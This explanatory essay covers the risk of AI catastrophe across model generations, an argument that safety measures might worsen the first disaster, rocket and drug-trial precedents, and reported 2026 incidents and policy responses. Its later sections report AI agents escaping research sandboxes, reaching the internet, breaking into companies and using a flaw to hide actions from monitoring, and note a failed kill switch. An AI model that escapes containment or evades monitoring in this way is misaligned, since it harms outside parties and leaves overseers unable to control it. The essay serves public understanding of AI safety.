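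One reader of Carlsmith's essay thinks even four kinds are too few, because people could lose control without any AI being able to take it from them. For example, they might hand over more and more decisions to AI assistants, a process they could technically stop but in practice never would.

### Is the first generation the most dangerous?

Surviving the first critical try does not end the danger, since a more powerful AI may come next. Suppose that each new generation of AI carries a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and that the risks are independent. The chance of surviving 35 generations is

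*0.98^35 ≈ 0.49*

If each of 35 generations, including the first, has a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all of them avoid it is slightly less than half. If a catastrophe does happen, there is only about a 4% chance that it happens in the first generation.

Whether the first generation stands out depends on how the risk changes afterwards. In each row below, the first generation has the same 2% risk:

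| Risk in later generations | Chance of surviving 35 generations | Chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, comes in the first generation |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 96% | 51% |
| Stays at 2% | 49% | 4% |
| Grows by a twentieth each time | 15% | 2% |

The first row shows reliability growth, as with airliners. People learn quickly, so the early machines account for most of the danger and the total stays small. In the last row, new abilities add danger faster than experience removes it. The popular belief that the first advanced machines will be the most dangerous is therefore partly optimistic, because it is true only if people get better at handling the later ones.

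If every new generation carries the same risk of catastrophe, however low, a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. People would have a real chance of avoiding one for ever only if they kept reducing the risk, stopped building new generations, or reached a point where safe systems reliably prevented dangerous ones from appearing.

None of these numbers is an estimate. The risks may also not be independent, just as the safeguards of a program that changes itself may not be. If the 2% is the chance of a single unknown problem, such as a fatal flaw in a widely used training method, then surviving the first few generations would be good evidence that later ones are safe, unless the flaw takes effect only above some level of ability.

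### Could safety work make the first disaster worse?

If people can learn from small failures but not from large ones, preventing the small ones might be a mistake. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne extend this idea into an argument against safety measures in general. They present it as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but most people will reject its conclusion.

They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from eventually falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet might break a bone, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

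Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure, because they delay the failure while AI keeps improving.
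4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together, these claims imply that people should not make AI safer. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three types of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can become. Causing damage is also easier than preventing it, just as hitting any part of a dartboard is easier than hitting the bullseye. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, random fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be.

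A second reply is that people could limit the damage when a system fails. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they doubt that such measures could keep up as systems become more powerful, and they point out that deaths cannot be undone.

The third reply, a more serious problem for the argument, is that people should care about the total damage from failures, not just the damage from the first. Suppose that the damage from a failure is the square of an AI's power. Without safety measures, the first failure comes at power 2 and does 4 units of damage. With them, it comes at power 5 and does 25, so safety measures seem to make things worse. But if developers without safety measures carry on after the early failure and suffer another at power 5 anyway, the total damage is 29.

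Withholding the chalk protects the climber because she cannot keep climbing with a broken leg, but AI companies can carry on after a failure. Microsoft released another chatbot after Tay, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Those incidents were far too small to count as failures by the paper's definition. A disaster that killed 10,000 people might well stop development, but the argument needs some reason to think it would.

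Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and somebody can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, but is obviously still right. They reply that with AI, nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. This is reasonable, but it depends on people learning from the early disaster and acting in time. Elsewhere in the paper, they answer critics who appeal to learning from failure by arguing that human institutions are probably too slow to keep up with AI. If that is right, an early disaster would do less to prevent a larger one.

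The first premise is also very strong. If failure is likely but not certain, a safety measure that makes it less likely can be worth having even if it makes the remaining failures worse. Suppose a disaster that does 10 units of damage is certain without the measure, and the measure leaves a one in three chance of a disaster that does 20. The expected damage falls from 10 units to about 6.7.

The third premise fits some safety measures much better than others. Training that makes a model more reliable works like the climber's chalk. It also makes the model more useful, so companies sell more of it, give it more important work and have more money to build the next one. A limit on what an AI can reach, or a method for detecting hidden aims, does not obviously help anyone build a more powerful system. Cappelen and colleagues allow for such cases near the end of their paper. They concede that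 climbing could be a great idea if somebody fixed handles to the rock face, because the climber could grab them on the way down, even though they would also let her get higher before she fell.

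## Does expecting danger make first machines safer?

Launch companies and drug developers already expect some first attempts to fail, and regulators make them plan so that a failure hurts few people or nobody.

### Launching a rocket that will probably fail

A new company with a new engine has roughly a 70% chance of failure on each of its first flights. US rules can still allow it to launch, because they limit the danger to the public rather than the chance of failure. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, permits a launch only if the expected number of casualties (deaths and serious injuries) among the public is at most 1 in 10,000. The risk to any one member of the public must be at most 1 in a million. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch sites have separate limits.

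Roughly speaking, the expected number of casualties is the chance of failure multiplied by the average number of casualties per failure. The less reliable a rocket is, the more harmless its failures have to be:

| Chance that the rocket fails | Most casualties the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in every 7,000 failures |
| 10% | 1 in every 1,000 failures |
| 1% | 1 in every 100 failures |

A company can meet the first of these limits by launching over the sea or an empty desert.

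This calculation goes wrong if the company underestimates the chance of failure, as developers of new rockets tend to do. A second rule doesn't depend on that estimate. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021) lists three ways to comply. The operator can show that no foreseeable type of failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened. It can fit a system that ends the flight if the rocket goes off course, usually by destroying it. Or it can point to the rocket's record of reliability, which a new rocket doesn't have. The 0.001 limit is stricter than the first limit for any rocket with less than a 10% chance of failure, and a company can't meet it by claiming that its rocket almost never fails.

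The system for ending a rocket's flight must act when the rocket crosses a preset limit. It must also act if the rocket is approaching a condition that could disable the system and might then cross a limit. Operators of small rockets can instead rely on containment, which means showing that the rocket doesn't have enough energy to leave an area they have cleared of people. After every flight, the operator must compare the data with its assumptions and resolve any discrepancy before the next flight.

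### The first people to take a drug

Drug developers usually begin human trials with a small dose and a few volunteers. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that strongly activates immune cells called T cells. Its developers hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases with it. Within minutes the men's T cells began releasing large amounts of signalling chemicals, and all six became critically ill. They survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a history of this type of antibody, says some had permanent injuries.

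The researchers had set the dose at a fraction of the amount that seemed harmless in animals. The review *TGN1412* calls this method "dangerously wrong" in this case. The method probably failed because the drug's target differs slightly between monkeys and people. The monkeys had released small amounts of the same chemicals, which should have made the researchers more cautious. People who hope to learn about dangerous AI from weaker systems face a similar difficulty, because a mild sign in a safe test may be their only warning.

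The researchers limited the dose and the number of volunteers, but they gave all six men the drug at almost the same time. The reaction began so quickly that treating one man first and watching him for a day would probably have spared the other five.

According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, the European Medicines Agency responded to the 2006 TGN1412 trial with a 2007 guideline on identifying and reducing the risks of first human trials. The guideline did not prevent a different kind of failure in 2016, when a volunteer in Rennes, France, died after taking another new drug. In earlier trials, people had taken other drugs that act on the same enzyme, so this one may have seemed less novel than TGN1412. The agency then revised its guideline, and *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* reports that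 the new version also covers trials that combine several early stages in one plan.

*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* describes how researchers later developed a better laboratory test, renamed TGN1412 as TAB08 and tried the drug again, at a much lower dose, against rheumatoid arthritis.

### Do the same methods work for AI?

These methods work only if somebody limits the possible harm before anyone knows what will go wrong, the failure becomes visible in time, and somebody can stop the attempt. AI developers only partly meet each of these conditions.

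AI developers limit harm mainly by running models in isolated environments. A launch operator can calculate how far a rocket could fly on its fuel, but nobody can calculate how far an agent could get if it looks for ways out. In September 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to the company's statement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The exercise is a good example of expecting failure and looking for it early, but it also showed that the containment had been weaker than OpenAI believed.

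Developers have often learned of AI failures weeks or months after they happened, whereas a rocket usually fails in full view. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. An AI that was waiting for an opportunity would be even harder to detect.

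Developers have made the most progress on the authority to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI introduced in August for its more capable models. If monitoring suggests a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike the engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch, they don't have to prove that continuing is unsafe.

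The authority to stop a system is of little use without a working switch, though. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed when an OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions on 20 September. This may be why OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

The company also holds the authority. The FAA can refuse to license a launch, but the US government has no similar power over AI models. Amodei proposed such a power in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Under his plan, as summarised in The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

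### Would one cooked cat be enough?

Companies may not need a regulator to make their robots safe if a single accident could ruin them. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that robot makers have strong economic reasons to build machines that understand human values. He imagined a badly designed household robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it doesn't realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. After such an incident, he wrote, "the domestic robot industry will be out of business."

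Besides relying on the market, Russell proposed designing machines that aim to satisfy human values, start out unsure what those values are, and learn about them from people's choices. Such a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person reaching for the switch has probably noticed a mistake the robot missed.

The cat is a favourable example for the market because the customer sees the harm on the same day, knows which machine did it and tells everyone. Even so, real accidents have seldom ruined a whole industry. Robert Williams's death in 1979 did not stop car makers from buying robots. Uber and General Motors gave up on robotaxis within a few years of their cars' worst accidents, but Waymo kept expanding. If the accidents contributed to those decisions, the market punished only the companies involved.

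The argument is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customers still got the service they paid for. Break-ins by Anthropic's own models evidently did not deter investors. A few months after disclosing them, the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

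Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, as the jury did in Williams's case. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants any new AI law to leave companies open to such claims. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and if the harm takes years to appear, the people who profited may have left. The market also reacts after the first disaster, so it offers little protection against one that nobody could recover from.

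### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Several companies and the White House acted on AI safety after the July attack, but some of this work had already begun.

OpenAI's pauses are the most clearly connected to the incidents. In August it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. The evidence about Astra might well have led to tighter security even without the attack. OpenAI wrote that the events had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards, which suggests that the work had already begun.

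OpenAI's expanded monitoring, one of the precautions, adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million.

The escape on 20 September led OpenAI to pause training for 11 days, until 1 October. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards. OpenAI paused despite facing this problem, which is the one in the race model.

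Anthropic's case is less clear. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no specific incident had caused this. The critical essay *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. But the attack on Hugging Face had helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down, so it probably influenced the decision even if it didn't trigger it.

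Anthropic used the pause partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). It also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. He presents Anthropic's measures as experiments that the company may change.

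The federal government preferred light regulation well before the incidents. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence"* describes a December 2025 order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with it. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for checking advanced models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says this seems to have been a reaction to the models' hacking abilities, which were causing concern before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

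On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agree to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. They also agree to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this clause to recent incidents that three signatories had disclosed. The accord has no legal force, and Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. The incidents seem to have affected what the government asked companies to do, without leading it to compel them or to slow development.

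Officials have since added some detail. The White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December it agreed dates with the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls and will aim to have its board committee meet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

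Expecting danger had led to safety policies and tests before 2026, but it did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused twice, both times after its agents had broken out. Anthropic's delay is the better example of a precaution taken before a specific failure, but it is small compared with what some people think necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement.

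### What fear costs

Fear can also do harm by keeping people from using a machine that is safer than the alternative. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. At that rate, a delay that left 100 million miles to human drivers would lead to about 310 extra injury crashes. Few people would blame these crashes on excessive caution, because each would look like an ordinary accident.

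Slower progress in medicine could also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That forecast is optimistic and comes from someone who sells AI, but a long delay would be harmful even if the benefit were much smaller. A six-week delay would do less harm, especially if it prevents an accident that would have led to a longer one.

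Fear can also direct attention to the wrong failure. A steel pole installed to guard against a runaway robot arm led to a die-cast operator's death in 1984. Cruise lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while human drivers injure people every day without a similar response. A developer facing this kind of reaction has a strong reason to prevent dramatic failures first, even if common ones do more harm in total. People also tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which adds to the problem.

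Repeated warnings may also stop people from listening. *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that AI companies have been calling their own products dangerous since 2019, and says the only new thing in November was Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index was adding it, so the rise isn't good evidence of what investors thought about safety, but it gave sceptics little reason to see the delay as a sacrifice.

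A warning can be sound even if nothing bad happens. Suppose experts correctly say that each of ten new models has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and that the risks are independent. The chance that all ten turn out harmless is

*0.9^10 ≈ 0.35*

The public would therefore hear ten justified warnings and see no disaster about a third of the time. A warning that leads a company to fix the problem also looks like a false alarm afterwards. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have prevented serious harm or none at all, and outsiders can't tell which.

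Outsiders can't easily check a company's precautions either. Only Anthropic's own documents show when it had planned to start training its next model, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could check both, so people would not have to rely on the company's word.
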